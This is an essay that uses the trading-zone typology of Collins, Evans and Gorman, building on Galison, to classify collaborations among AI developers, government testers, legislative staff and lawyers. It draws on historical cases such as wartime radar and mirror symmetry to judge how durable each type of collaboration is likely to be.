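# Types of trading zone in AI safety: how the Collins, Evans and Gorman typology classifies collaborations and what it implies about their durability

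## What a trading zone is

A trading zone is a setting in which groups with different concepts and practices work together despite problems translating between them. The historian of science Peter Galison introduced the term to explain how physicists and engineers built radar sets and particle detectors together even though they often meant different things by the same words. In 2007, Harry Collins, Robert Evans and Michael Gorman, three scholars of science and technology, expanded the idea into a typology that sorts collaborations by whether anyone forces the groups to cooperate and whether the groups end up merging. AI safety work brings together people with similar differences: engineers who build AI models, officials who test them, staff who draft laws about them and lawyers who interpret those laws. The typology can help assess which of these collaborations will outlast the people and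 politics that started them.

### The puzzle of incommensurability

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued in the 1960s that a scientific revolution changes the meaning of a science's basic terms. His standard example was mass. In Newton's mechanics, a body's mass is the same at every speed, but physicists who follow Einstein have often used the word for a quantity that increases with speed. Kuhn held that one can measure the two in the same way only at low speeds, and that even then they are different concepts. Such theories are incommensurable, meaning that no neutral language can express both without loss. Paul Feyerabend, another philosopher, went further, claiming that what scientists see as one measurement of mass is really two experiments, one for each theory.

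Kuhn identified a scientific community by its members' agreement on what exists, how to investigate it and what the basic laws are, and by its separate journals and meetings. In *Trading Zone*, an excerpt from his 1997 book *Image and Logic*, Galison found that these criteria fit twentieth-century physics awkwardly. Theorists, experimenters and instrument makers each had separate journals, conferences and increasingly separate doctoral training, and few people moved between the groups. Their work also changed at different times. For example, experimenters kept measuring spectra and specific heats throughout the quantum revolution of 1926–27.

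Galison had hoped that this would help him answer Kuhn. If experimental practice continued through a break in theory, the layers could hold each other together. But theorists and experimenters often disagreed about which entities existed and how to demonstrate them, so by Kuhn's criteria they were separate communities. The gap Kuhn saw between successive theories therefore also separated colleagues working at the same time. In his 2010 retrospective essay *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison recalls wanting a picture like a stone wall and getting one of "fragile, delaminating plywood".

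Yet the groups did cooperate, even over mass. In the early 1900s Hendrik Lorentz and Max Abraham thought that an electron's mass came entirely from its interaction with its own electromagnetic field. Einstein set that programme aside and started from clocks and rulers. The experimenters Kaufmann and Bucherer sent fast electrons through electric and magnetic fields and worked out the electrons' mass from the deflection, at just the speeds where comparison ought to have been impossible. All the theorists took the results seriously. Lorentz conceded for a time that his theory had failed, and Einstein accepted that Kaufmann's measurement was relevant, though he doubted that it had been done properly. Galison accepts the point that Kuhn and Feyerabend had pressed hardest, that no observation language is free of theory, but he denies that people need such a language to work together.

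### Agreeing on the exchange

Galison drew the idea of a trading zone from anthropology. Suppose one person trades a salt shaker for a statuette. The statuette may be a religious object to the person giving it up and an ornament to the person receiving it, and neither has to know this. They only have to agree that one object is worth the other. Galison takes a real case from the southern Cauca Valley in Colombia, where some peasants believed that a godparent who hid a banknote during a baptism could divert the baptism from the child to the note. They believed the note would later return to its owner and bring other notes with it. The landowners attributed no such powers to money, but the same peasants bought eggs in the landowners' shops without difficulty.

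Physicists trade in a similar way. A theorist may predict a particle with near certainty because the rest of the theory fails without it, while an experimenter treats the prediction as one more hypothesis to test on the next run of data. They disagree about how much confidence the prediction deserves, but they agree on what would count as finding the particle. Galison calls this incomplete coordination, in which people agree within a restricted area well enough to act, while continuing to disagree outside it.

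### Jargon, pidgin and creole

People can make a single exchange without speaking, but regular trade needs some shared language. Galison took his terms for such languages from linguists who study border regions. A jargon is a handful of shared terms. A pidgin is a contact language with a reduced grammar and vocabulary, built from at least two existing languages, and is nobody's native language. A creole is a pidgin that speakers have extended enough for children to grow up speaking it. One of his examples is Police Motu, in what is now Papua New Guinea. The Motu people used a simplified form of their language to trade pots for game. The colonial police, many of whom did not speak Motu, adopted this simplified form and expanded it, and it eventually became developed enough for radio programmes.

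Scientists also simplify for outsiders. In the 1960s the theorists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell wrote a two-volume textbook on quantum field theory. The first volume, for experimenters, gives rules for calculating with Feynman diagrams, which are pictures of particle collisions used to compute how likely each collision is. The second, for theorists, supplies the proofs. Galison points out that the central symbol has a different meaning in each volume. In the first it stands for the wave function of a single particle, and in the second for a field that can create and destroy particles at every point in space and time. Readers of the two volumes can agree on how electrons scatter even though they have different ideas of what the world contains.

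Wartime radar is the fullest example. The Radiation Laboratory at MIT, founded in late 1940, put physicists and electrical engineers at adjacent desks. The new radar used microwaves, whose wavelength is about the size of an ordinary electrical component, so energy leaked out of the components and the engineers' usual circuit theory failed. The physicists could start from Maxwell's equations for the electromagnetic field, but nobody could design equipment quickly by solving them anew for every bend in a pipe. The theorist Julian Schwinger, whose group had to produce usable rules, gradually adopted a device from the engineers, the equivalent circuit. An equivalent circuit ignores what physically happens inside a component and represents it as a simple imaginary circuit that gives the same output for the same input. Engineers had long used this method for loudspeakers.

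Galison insists that this was not translation, because the rules described microwave circuits that neither physicists nor radio engineers had dealt with before the war, and terms such as voltage and resistance did not carry over in any simple way. The laboratory at first produced a jargon that connected bits of field theory to bits of circuit talk. Seminars and then courses expanded it until, after the war, the pidgin had become a creole and students could train in microwave electronics without belonging to either parent field. Biochemistry likewise grew from a few joint efforts by biologists and chemists into a discipline in which people now spend whole careers. But Galison warns that this development is not guaranteed, and he knows of pidgins that died out.

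Two other details are relevant to how long such arrangements last. The physicists ran the radar programme and had far more prestige than the engineers, but influence went both ways. Schwinger later said that his radar work had shown him how to isolate what an experiment actually measures, an approach he used in his postwar theory of electrons and light. Galison also reports a conjecture from linguistics that a pidgin is more stable where three or more languages meet, since no one group can absorb it back into its own language. He wonders whether the large wartime laboratories benefited in the same way from having so many kinds of specialist, but admits this is speculative.

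### A trading zone of one number

The smallest trading zone on record began with a disagreement over arithmetic. Enumerative geometers count the curves of a given type that lie on a given shape. In this case, they were counting rational curves, which can be traced out by a single parameter, on the quintic threefold, the set of solutions to one degree-five equation in four-dimensional projective space. Manin (2014), in *Forgotten Motives*, writes n(d) for the number of such curves of degree d. Mathematicians already knew that n(1) = 2,875 and n(2) = 609,250. Two Norwegians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, wrote a computer program to find n(3).

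String theorists came to the same quantity from physics. Their theory needs six extra dimensions of space, folded into a shape called a Calabi–Yau manifold, and the quintic threefold is one of these. There was evidence that such shapes come in pairs that yield identical physics, a relation known as mirror symmetry. Philip Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa and two colleagues used it as a shortcut. On the quintic, a certain physical quantity includes a correction from every rational curve, which makes it very hard to compute. On the mirror shape the same quantity has no such corrections. They computed it there, carried the result back and read off the number of curves in each degree from a single series. For degree three the two groups had:

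- physicists: n(3) = 317,206,375
- mathematicians: n(3) = 2,682,549,425

Neither side could follow the other's reasoning. In SMRI's *Oxford University mathematicians Xenia de la Ossa and Philip Candelas in conversation* (2024), Candelas recalls that geometers backed the Norwegians because they understood the method in principle, while the physicists pointed to their paper. He also remembers mathematicians who shut the office door before talking to a physicist because they feared it might hurt their chances of tenure. Then Ellingsrud and Strømme found an error in their code. The corrected program gave 317,206,375, and an e-mail went round saying that physics had won.

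The accounts differ on dates. Galison puts the episode in 1990. Manin, quoting the physicist Brian Greene, says both sides announced their numbers at a Berkeley meeting in 1991 and the error came to light about a month later. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Explore Mirror Link Between Two Geometric Worlds* (2018) places that meeting in May. Candelas remembers the dispute taking a year. These dates would be consistent if the argument was already under way some months before the Berkeley meeting, though none of the accounts gives that sequence.

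Galison says that for a moment the number was all the two groups had in common, though they must also have agreed on the question it answered, or their numbers could not have conflicted. This let each group test a method it could not follow. Afterwards the mathematicians wanted the physicists' shortcut, and the physicists wanted to understand the spaces in which their strings moved. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed. Meanwhile, a few people worked as translators. Candelas believes no one understood the geometer Victor Batyrev when he lectured at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Another geometer, Sheldon Katz, later explained Batyrev's construction in terms physicists could use, and it redirected their work for years. Oxford now gets students with degrees in both subjects. These groups traded because each had something the other wanted for its own purposes,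 whereas war and government had pushed the radar engineers together.

### Where the concept applies

Galison restricts the term "trading zone" to contact between quasi-stable subcultures, because it would add nothing if it covered every conversation between specialists. A quasi-stable subculture is a group whose practices mostly stay the same over a given period. The practices must also occur together, so that someone who uses one of the group's methods will usually share its other methods, its standard of proof and its idea of good work. Whether a given set of people meets these conditions is a question of fact. Theorists and experimenters formed such groups in twentieth-century physics but not in Galileo's time, and dividing Gregor Mendel's work on heredity into a theoretical and an experimental part would distort it.

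The groups need not be scientific. Galison cites Boyd Fuller's research on water disputes in the Florida Everglades, where regulators, tribal groups, environmentalists and farmers had values that nobody could reconcile. They negotiated a limited set of recommendations on water management without giving up those values. So the concept can, in principle, apply to lawmaking or regulation.

The main parties in AI safety are frontier developers, government testers, legislative staff and lawyers. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Government testers, such as the staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, examine these models on behalf of a state. Developers and testers both rely on model evaluations to estimate what a model can do or tends to do. These are structured tests that set a model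 tasks, or put it in a contrived situation, and score the outcome. Legislative staff brief lawmakers, bargain over wording and help draft bills. Lawyers, in companies and in public bodies, work out what a text obliges someone to do and what would prove that they had done it.

Lawyers fairly clearly meet Galison's condition, because they have a long common training and their own standards of evidence, and these change slowly. Legislative staff come and go with elections, but they meet it too, because committee procedures and drafting conventions stay and only the practice has to be stable. An evaluation result might pass between such groups much as the statuette did. To an engineer, a model's score on a hacking task is an estimate that depends on how hard the testers tried to draw the ability out. A legislative aide may see the same score as a reason for a legal threshold, and a company's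 lawyer may see it as a record of what the company knew and when.

Developers and government testers are a harder case. Both run evaluations, often with similar tools, and where a government hires its testers from the companies or from the same doctoral programmes, the two groups may work in almost the same way despite having different employers. If they then disagree over access to a model or over what to publish, the cause is conflicting interests, and a better common language will not resolve the dispute.

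The field as a whole may also be too unsettled for the condition to hold. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the American Sociological Association, combines an analysis of technical safety experiments, a map of who publishes with whom and a reading of job advertisements. It describes AI safety as a space between fields and as a trading zone where universities, AI firms, non-profits and governments collaborate and exchange capital. The map shows that people with mixed credentials link the academic and commercial worlds, and the organisations advertising jobs are themselves unsure what the work consists of. The paper treats this ambiguity as productive and rejects the view that it is a sign of immaturity or deception.

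That is a looser use of the term than Galison's. People with mixed credentials might be the first native speakers of a creole, or they might be evidence that there were never two settled groups to trade with each other. Publication networks are not enough to tell which, because they show who works with whom, not whether the collaborators mean different things by "risk" or "safe". The condition has to be checked for each pair of parties. It seems to hold between engineers and lawyers or legislative staff, but much less clearly between two teams of evaluators.

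## The two questions that sort collaborations into types

Galison argues that two settled groups manage to work together by building a language between them. Collins, Evans and Gorman agree that this happened in biochemistry, but they think it is only one of several solutions. Their *Trading zones revisited* (2017) restates and extends the typology they published in 2007. They call the groups forms of life, a term from the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Peter Winch for the shared practices and language that make a group's concepts intelligible to its members. A form of life can be very large or very small, and small ones exist inside larger ones. A trading zone arises wherever two forms of life deal with each other and have trouble translating. When nothing needs translating, as between two teams of evaluators with the same methods, Collins and colleagues call the exchange ordinary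 trade.

### Coercion and merging

The typology sorts collaborations by two questions: how much coercion brought the cooperation about, and how far the groups have merged by the end. Both answers are matters of degree. The four resulting types are ideal types, simplified extremes that real collaborations resemble more or less closely.

| | Groups end up merged | Groups stay distinct |
|---|---|---|
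| Little coercion | Interlanguage | Fractionated (through a boundary object or through interactional expertise) |
| Strong coercion | Subversive | Enforced |

In an interlanguage trading zone, two groups cooperate willingly and gradually become one, as biologists and chemists did in biochemistry. *Building a Transdisciplinary Trading Zone* (Rosbach, 2010) applies the typology to a team of biologists and programmers and identifies this type with the fully developed creole. Two groups that still speak a pidgin would then be only partway to an interlanguage trading zone. In a fractionated trading zone, the groups also cooperate willingly but keep their own ways of working and share only a small part of them.

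In an enforced trading zone, one group compels another to take part, and the two remain as different as before. The 2007 paper's example is the rowers of a Roman galley. As Rosbach recounts, the rowers received food, water and their lives in return for their labour, and they learned just enough of their masters' language to carry out simple tasks. The masters kept their expertise to themselves and made little effort to learn from the rowers.

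In a subversive trading zone, one group's language gradually displaces the other's until using it seems normal. Rosbach's examples are Microsoft Windows and the VHS videotape format, whose dominance left users with few alternatives. Nobody ordered people to buy VHS recorders, so "coercion" here has to include the pressure created by a lack of alternatives. The examples fit the other axis less well, because owners of rival video recorders hardly belonged to different forms of life. A closer example would be a profession that had to report its work in another profession's categories and after some years could no longer describe it any other way.

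Rosbach observes that one language becomes dominant in both coerced types. The two seem to differ in what the weaker group speaks among itself. Galley rowers could keep using their own languages, whereas in a subversive zone the old language eventually has no speakers left.

The four types are enforced, subversive, interlanguage and fractionated, and the fractionated type has two varieties, boundary-object and interactional-expertise. It is easy to mistake these varieties for separate types and leave out the subversive one. That would leave no name for a collaboration in which, say, a regulator ends up thinking in the vocabulary of the companies it regulates.

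### Sharing only a part

The fractionated cell has two varieties because groups that stay distinct can share either an object or a language. A boundary object is one that several groups use in different ways while it stays recognisably the same. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of biology James Griesemer coined the term in a study of a Californian zoology museum. Rosbach gives the example of banknotes that one group spends and another, which has no use for them as money, burns as kindling. The groups need no common language, but the object must be definite enough to trade and flexible enough for each group to use in its own way. Collins and colleagues warn that people often use the term loosely and should check that it explains something.

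The other variety depends on interactional expertise, which is fluency in a specialty's language without the ability to do its work. Someone who can do the work has contributory expertise. Collins, a sociologist, learned to discuss gravitational-wave physics with physicists although he could not run their experiments. The 2007 paper assumed that in this kind of zone every member of each group would learn the other group's language, which would take a lot of time and resources for groups of any size. In two of the four additions that Collins and colleagues made in 2017, a few people learn the language for everyone else.

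The first of these is the ambassador, a member of one group who spends long enough with another to learn its language and then represents its thinking at home. Their example comes from the search for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time from certain violent events in space. When a detector picks up a possible signal, the physicists need to alert astronomers quickly so they can point their telescopes at the source. The two groups had to agree on which candidate signals, or triggers, were worth an alert, and the physicists sent some of their members to spend time among astronomers. On 24 December 2016 one member of the physics collaboration wrote to the others that "our EM partners would prefer we send out more triggers than less". The "EM partners" were the astronomers, who mostly observe light, radio waves and other electromagnetic radiation.

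The email tells the physicists how astronomers would react to a proposal, without translating any astronomical concept into the terms of physics. Collins and colleagues call this representing, as opposed to translating. They hold that translation between very different groups is always incomplete and may be impossible, but a group can still consider another's likely reactions when making a decision.

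A referred expert is someone trained in one group who joins another and represents the first group there, as some former astrophysicists did when they joined the gravitational-wave collaboration. Unlike ambassadors, who learn a new trade, referred experts bring one with them and have to learn only their new colleagues' language. Collins and colleagues add that the recruits must act as emissaries, so an astrophysicist who joined and simply carried on doing astrophysics would not count.

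### Buying a result

The third addition is the deliverables model, in which one side supplies a specified product without needing to know its use. A gravitational-wave laboratory might hire someone to install a seismometer of a given sensitivity at a given place, with computer-readable output. The installer does not need to know about the scientific instrument nearby, or that physicists will use the readings to discard stretches of data contaminated by ground vibrations. The physicists do all the work of fitting the seismometer into the experiment.

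Collins and colleagues once hired a software firm to write a program for their Imitation Games, experiments in which a judge questions people and tries to tell real members of a group from those imitating them. They expected the firm's programmers to adjust the product as they came to understand the research, but the firm built what the specification described and charged extra for every change. The researchers eventually took on their own programmer, who finished the job and joined the team. They concluded that a buyer who cannot fully specify the expertise in advance should absorb it rather than purchase it. This is a single episode told by the dissatisfied customer, and the firm might reply that a fixed specification was its only protection against endless revisions. That reply would still support the researchers' conclusion, because a supplier who fears open-ended demands has good reason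 not to learn what the customer really needs.

Collins and colleagues place deliverables in the enforced cell, next to the galley slaves. They acknowledge that payment is less brutal than slavery, but argue that in both cases only the buyer or master has to understand what the work is for. The enforced cell therefore covers people who cannot leave as well as people who need not understand the work. Galley rowers fit both descriptions, while seismometer installers fit only the second because they can turn the job down. Most commercial testing contracts in AI will resemble the installers' case, so it helps to record separately whether people can leave and whether they need to understand the work.

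The last addition, the multidisciplinary project, is a deliverables contract with many suppliers, in which each specialist contributes a piece without understanding the others. Collins and colleagues think it is not really a trading zone. It can work only if the manager has at least interactional expertise in every discipline. They complain that funders usually assume the pieces will fit together by themselves, which they think hardly ever happens. They found no example of this category.

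Some evidence suggests that such managers exist. Cardiff University's *Publications* page lists a paper by Collins and Gary Sanders based on interviews with two directors of large scientific projects. The directors had to make technical decisions about sciences to which they had never contributed, and the researchers doing the science had to accept those decisions. Collins and Sanders attribute the directors' success to their interactional expertise and their experience of research in other fields. The paper draws on only two directors, both successful, so it can't show how rare the ability is.

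### Zones inside zones, and zones that change

According to the abstract of the 2007 paper, reproduced on the Cardiff page, one trading zone can be nested inside another and a collaboration can move from type to type. Nesting helps to classify Galison's radar laboratory. The war left physicists and engineers little choice about cooperating, and they ended up with a common language. A literal reading of the table would therefore put them in the subversive cell, even though neither group's language displaced the other's. It makes more sense to see an outer zone, in which a government at war pressed specialists into service, and an inner one, in which the specialists dealt with each other fairly freely and built a creole. The question about coercion should therefore always include who is doing the coercing, because a partner who forces the cooperation can also impose its own language, while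 a third party that forces both partners together may leave them free to work out their own.

Even small collaborations can combine types. *Integrating ethicists and social scientists into cutting edge research and technological development* (Gorman, Calleja-López et al., 2013) describes how Gorman, a psychologist, and Groves, a materials scientist, supervised a student together. All three liked hiking, so Groves suggested that they call the world's large problems distant mountains and the student's project a bridge over a stream on the way there. Gorman also learned enough materials science to discuss which experiments the student should do, though he could not have done any of them himself. The group was building a small joint vocabulary while relying on interactional expertise.

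Gravitational-wave research is also the clearest example of a collaboration changing type. When the physicists built the first large detectors, they named the project the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, or LIGO, and astronomers objected that it was a physics experiment, not an observatory. Ambassadors and referred experts were useful while the two fields were that far apart. Once the detectors began to find signals, the objection no longer applied. Collins and colleagues already saw the first signs of the communities merging and expected them to form a single enterprise soon. If they are right, the trading zone ended because the project succeeded.

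Rosbach reports a case study by Lekelia Jenkins of a trading zone that began, changed and then failed. Jenkins found that groups moved from one type to another because they had adopted new goals or because the existing exchange no longer met their old ones. Many of these moves were abrupt, but a move to interactional expertise took longer because people had to learn a language and get to know each other better. Rosbach also describes three stages that Gorman set out in 2002. In the first, some people set the goals on their own and hand the work to experts. In the second, a few members learn enough to interpret between the groups. In the third, some members can do the work of more than one field, and the groups form a new, shared view of the problem.

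### Galison's single scale

Galison describes many of the same phenomena without dividing them into types. His 2010 essay treats boundary objects, extreme inequality and interactional expertise as three limits, in the mathematical sense, of the trading zone. He compares them with the factor 1/√(1 − v²/c²) from relativity, where v is an object's speed and c is the speed of light. The same formula gives a value of practically 1 at everyday speeds and a value that grows towards infinity as v approaches c.

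At one limit, the groups exchange objects that have no rules for combining them. The plants and animals in Star and Griesemer's museum were useful to several professions, but the collection never became its own field the way algebraic geometry did. Galison compares a boundary object to a trading language viewed at a single moment, when one can see the vocabulary but is not looking at the grammar.

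Another is the point at which one group is so much stronger that the other contributes nothing. Galison imagines a laboratory that operates like a colonial outpost and refuses all local materials, machinery and staff. He doubts that such a complete imbalance has ever existed, since enslaved people profoundly changed even the societies that enslaved them. For ordinary unequal exchanges, he asks what each side contributes. Some linguists argue that the weaker group often supplies the grammar of a contact language and the stronger group the vocabulary. Galison suspects that radar followed this pattern, with engineers supplying the methods of calculation and physicists the terms, but he does not claim that it holds everywhere.

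The remaining limit concerns the simplified speech specialists use with outsiders. When physicists building a detector at CERN had to talk to cryogenic and structural engineers, they discussed gases, circuit failure rates and radiation resistance instead of the Higgs particle. Specialists also talk informally among themselves over lunch, without calculations. Galison thinks an interactional expert is an outsider who has learned to speak in this way.

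Galison finds Collins's evidence for interactional expertise persuasive, so both agree that an outsider can learn to hold a professional conversation with physicists. They disagree about what the outsider has learned. Collins and colleagues think it is the group's own language, with only the practice missing. Galison thinks it is a reduced version of that language, effective but without proofs and detailed calculations. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether a safety test measures what it is meant to measure, and the answer depends on a statistical detail. Collins's view implies that a policy adviser who has spent enough time among engineers should be able to follow the dispute, while Galison's implies that the adviser may misunderstand it despite speaking fluently in every meeting.

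The two approaches also lead an observer to look for different things when one side is much weaker. Someone who has put a collaboration in the enforced cell has little reason to ask what the stronger side is learning from the weaker, because in that type the stronger side hardly tries to learn. Galison would expect some influence and look for it, as he did when he found radio engineering inside postwar theories of the electron. His caution seems right for any real case, since the cells are ideal types. But the typology separates whether people may leave from whether their groups are merging, while his scale combines the two. Both bear directly on how long a collaboration will last, so the table is the better starting point here.

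### Typing a collaboration in progress

The table sorts collaborations partly by their end-state, which nobody can observe while a collaboration is still going on. Collins and colleagues give no procedure for classifying ongoing collaborations in their 2017 paper, but their categories suggest one.

It starts with deciding who the groups are, and the obvious division may be the wrong one. Rosbach went to study a team of biologists and computer scientists and found that the main tension ran between members who had worked in industry, who wanted useful tools, and members from universities, who wanted research and publications. Once the groups are clear, four questions place the collaboration:

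- Can each side leave without penalty, and if not, who imposes the penalty? This covers coercion, including the pressure of having no alternative.
- What do the groups share? It may be a specification, a document that both use, one group's language or a new language.
- Who understands the whole? If only one side does, the other is supplying a deliverable, whether or not anyone forces it to.
- Do newcomers learn a joint language? Recruits who learn one show that the groups are merging, well before the process is complete.

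In an invented example, a developer pays an outside firm to test how well a new model can hack into computer systems before its release. The contract lists 200 tasks, the number of attempts at each and the format for the results. The firm's staff have access to the model for three weeks and return a table of scores, without knowing what score would delay the release. Either company can leave by declining to renew. The two share only a specification, only the developer understands the whole project, and recruits on each side learn their own employer's methods. This is the voluntary form of the deliverables model. It has the weakness that Collins and colleagues found in their software contract. If a tester notices the model behaving strangely outside the listed tasks, nothing in the contract gives the firm a reason to investigate.

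Each of the following examples changes one fact in the original contract. In the first, the firm may keep the scores and use them to compare models from different developers. The developer still uses the table as evidence for a release decision, but the firm now also uses it as an entry in a research series. This makes the table a boundary object and the collaboration fractionated.

If the firm instead sends two testers to work beside the developer's engineers for six months and then return, they are ambassadors. Gorman and colleagues describe a similar visitor, the political scientist Shannon Conley, who joined a genetics laboratory in Vancouver for three months. The laboratory's members at first feared that she had come to look for damaging information about them. They urged her to learn the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, and she learned it well enough to teach it to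 a doctoral student in another laboratory, which helped her become more of a member of the group. Testers would probably meet more suspicion than Conley did, because their job is to find faults. If the two testers took permanent posts at the developer, they would be referred experts for as long as they continued to speak for the outside firm's way of thinking, and ordinary employees after that.

A law that forbids the sale of untested models changes the answer to the first question. The developer can no longer leave the collaboration without giving up its product, though the testing firm still can. If the firm also keeps its tasks secret, so that no one can train the model to pass them, the developer must hand over its model without knowing exactly what the testers will do with it. The collaboration is then close to the enforced type, and the developer is the coerced party even though it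 is the one paying. If the developer's engineers instead help design the tests, the law forms an outer, coercive zone, and the two companies can cooperate inside it much as before.

Coercion can also develop without any law. Suppose the developer becomes the firm's only customer. The firm adopts the developer's risk categories for all its work, and its recruits learn no others. Nobody has given an order and the firm is legally free to leave, but it would have to close if it did. If the firm's staff eventually cannot describe a danger that the developer's categories omit, the zone has become subversive.

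If the developer hires five more firms, each to test for a different danger, the project becomes multidisciplinary. Someone at the developer then has to know enough about all six subjects to notice when a result in one changes the meaning of a result in another.

Finally, if the two companies set up a joint training course and teach terms that neither used before, this could be the start of an interlanguage zone. The course alone is weak evidence, since people can drop a jargon as easily as they pick it up. Stronger evidence would be a recruit who moves between the companies without relearning anything, or who can explain the work only in the joint vocabulary.

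## What each type implies about how a collaboration ends

Collins, Evans and Gorman use their typology to describe collaborations, not to predict how long they will last, so any prediction about endings is an inference from it. In the abstract of their 2007 paper, they discuss how a collaboration might move from one type of trading zone to another, but they don't say which types endure. Collins and colleagues come a little closer in the 2017 restatement, where they call the ambassadors and referred experts of gravitational-wave physics "temporary phenomena" and doubt that multidisciplinary projects will often succeed. Galison regards the general question as open. He would like to know why a limited trading zone moves some disputes forward while other attempts fail, and he thinks the answer could help people set up better ones.

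### What it means to last

A collaboration is durable if it survives changes in staff, political leadership and the partners' interests. Its age is poor evidence of durability. A ten-year-old partnership run by the same six people under one government has faced none of these changes, while a three-year-old partnership that has replaced its founders and come through an election has faced two. Recording whether the groups kept working together after each change is more informative.

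The language that specialists develop in a collaboration can outlast the collaboration itself. In *Large-Scale Innovative Projects as Temporary Trading Zones*, the management scholars Lenfle and Söderlund (2019) re-examine the wartime radar laboratory at MIT, which brought together specialists with no common language. At its peak the laboratory had a staff of nearly 4,000, and the wider project involved 20 universities and 40 companies. It stopped work at the end of 1945, after about five years, but the shared language survived. In 1951 the diagrams that its physicists and engineers had developed together appeared in a handbook on waveguides, the hollow metal pipes that carry microwaves. The handbook belonged to a series that helped to build the postwar electronics industry.

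An object can outlive a collaboration too. Specimens like those in Star and Griesemer's museum can stay in their drawers long after the professions that shared them have stopped dealing with each other. An observer should therefore ask three things separately:

- Do the groups still exchange work, and do people who arrived after the founders left take part?
- Do outsiders use the collaboration's terms, and in the same sense?
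- Does more than one group still use the shared object for its own purposes?

A collaboration can end without having failed. A sponsor who sets up a project for a single task expects it to close when the task is done.

### Why the type should matter

The definitions of the types suggest how a collaboration might end, because each type depends on something different to keep people cooperating. An enforced zone depends on a penalty, a fractionated zone on a usable object or a few fluent people, an interlanguage zone on a supply of trained newcomers, and a subversive zone on the lack of any other language. The collaboration may have started for a different reason. War brought the physicists and the radar engineers together, but courses in microwave electronics kept their language going after the war.

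The next premise is that a collaboration fails when its support disappears and nothing replaces it. Losing that support may not end the collaboration, because the groups can move to another type of trading zone, as those in Lekelia Jenkins's case study did before their collaboration failed.

The last premise is that different events remove different supports for a collaboration. Repealing a law removes a penalty but doesn't affect a training course. A resignation can leave a collaboration without its only fluent member, even if the law stays the same. Suppose a developer pays a firm to test its model, and the firm's most experienced tester resigns. If the firm only has to deliver a table of scores, it assigns someone else and the developer may not notice. If the tester was the only person who could explain each company's thinking to the other, their next disagreement may end the relationship.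 If the companies run a joint course, one of its graduates can take over.

If these premises hold, a collaboration's type indicates which event would end it and what its decline would look like, but not when it would end. For example, a penalty lasts as long as someone is able and willing to impose it, which could be a month or a century.

| Type | What holds it together | What would end it | Early sign | What would refute the prediction |
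|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced | A penalty for leaving | The enforcer disappears or stops punishing | The weaker side does the minimum and tries doing less | The exchange continues unchanged long after the penalty has gone |
| Deliverables, freely contracted | Payment for a product the buyer can specify | The buyer comes to need things that nobody can specify in advance | Arguments over what the contract covers | The supplier keeps meeting new, unspecified needs without learning what they are for |
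| Fractionated, boundary object | An object that each group finds useful | One group stops needing the object, or changes it until another cannot use it | A group starts keeping its own version | The groups cooperate as before although the object has become useless to one of them |
| Fractionated, interactional expertise | A few fluent people | They leave without successors | The same person attends every joint meeting and nobody is learning the job | Cooperation continues as before after they leave, though nobody else has learned the language |
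| Interlanguage | Newcomers who learn the joint language | Training stops, or never starts | Recruits learn only a parent field's language | The joint language keeps gaining users although nobody teaches it |
| Subversive | The lack of another language to work in | A rival language appears | People privately describe problems that the official terms leave out | The weaker group returns to its old terms as soon as the pressure lifts |

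When the pressure stops, the weaker group in an enforced zone can go back to its own language, but in a subversive zone hardly anyone still speaks it, so the collaboration should continue. A coerced collaboration should therefore be fragile while people who remember the old way of working are still there, and much harder to undo after they retire.

The claim that interlanguage zones end in a merger is circular, because one axis of the typology is what Collins and colleagues call the "final degree of melding". A merger can therefore never count as a successful prediction. The table's predictions about how a collaboration will respond to a particular loss are not circular, because an observer can choose the type beforehand from what is visible at the time: whether each side can leave, what the groups share and what newcomers learn. For example, an observer could classify a collaboration as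 enforced in March, then test the prediction when the law behind it lapses in September.

The classification could still be unreliable. Two observers might disagree about whether recruits are learning a joint language or just a few useful terms. If people who read the same records often assign the same case to different types, the predictions are too vague to test.

### Languages that died and languages that survived

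Galison reports that some of the pidgins people made from Korean and English during the Korean War disappeared when the fighting stopped. That fits the table, in which a joint language dies out if nobody teaches it to newcomers. Radar's joint language also came out of a war, but courses and later a handbook kept it going.

The two cases differ in demand as well as teaching. The electronics industry needed people who understood microwaves, while it is unclear whether anyone still needed the pidgins. The two explanations are hard to separate because companies will pay for courses in a language they need. It would help to find a language that lost its users while its courses were still full, which would point to demand, or one that industry wanted but that died because nobody taught it, which would point to teaching.

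Peacetime efforts can fail as well. After 1945, nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists, who work on radiation protection, hoped to build a joint field called neutronics. Galison says that it more or less perished, and that iatrogenics, whose creators had hoped to join Newton's mechanics to physiology, disappeared after the eighteenth century. He does not say why either field failed, so they are not evidence that a lack of trained newcomers was the cause, but they do show that enthusiastic founders are not enough. Neutronics also counts slightly against the conjecture that a contact language is more stable where three or more groups meet, since it had three parent professions.

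From 1974 to 1985, another team, based at Stanford, worked on a particle detector called the Time Projection Chamber, with its experts scattered across different sites. Lenfle and Söderlund, who take the case from Galison's book, argue that this dispersal kept the team from developing a common language and left major coordination problems unsolved. When the work fell behind schedule, the project manager wrote a memo urging that next time they "build a circus tent to house everyone". The radar laboratory had done something similar by seating its staff according to the component they were building, such as the antenna or the receiver.

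The detector project lasted eleven years, about twice as long as the radar laboratory. Its members relied on planning charts and a formal division of tasks, which can serve as boundary objects. The laboratory had a much richer joint language, but it closed because the war ended. These two cases show that a richer joint language doesn't always make a collaboration last longer, though they can't show that the type of trading zone has no effect on how long it lasts.

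Everyone who classifies these cases already knows how they ended, so they may call a pidgin shallow because it died out or deep because it survived. Lenfle and Söderlund's five-phase model of how an interlanguage grows has a related problem. In the model, someone sets up the project, the experts clash, shared terms and prototypes emerge, the team puts them to use and, in some cases, textbooks or other organisations adopt them. Lenfle and Söderlund derived these phases largely from the radar laboratory, so its history cannot also be used to test them, and they leave the testing to later research. The known cases are also a biased sample, because a failed joint field may leave only a sentence in somebody's essay, while a successful one leaves departments and textbooks.

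The historical cases are best treated as illustrations, and the typology needs a fairer test. A historian could collect the records of every joint project that one funder started in a given year, including the failures, and remove everything written after the third year. Colleagues who did not know the outcomes would then name each project's type and predict the loss that would end it. If their predictions were no better than guessing that every project would end when its money ran out, the typology would have added nothing.

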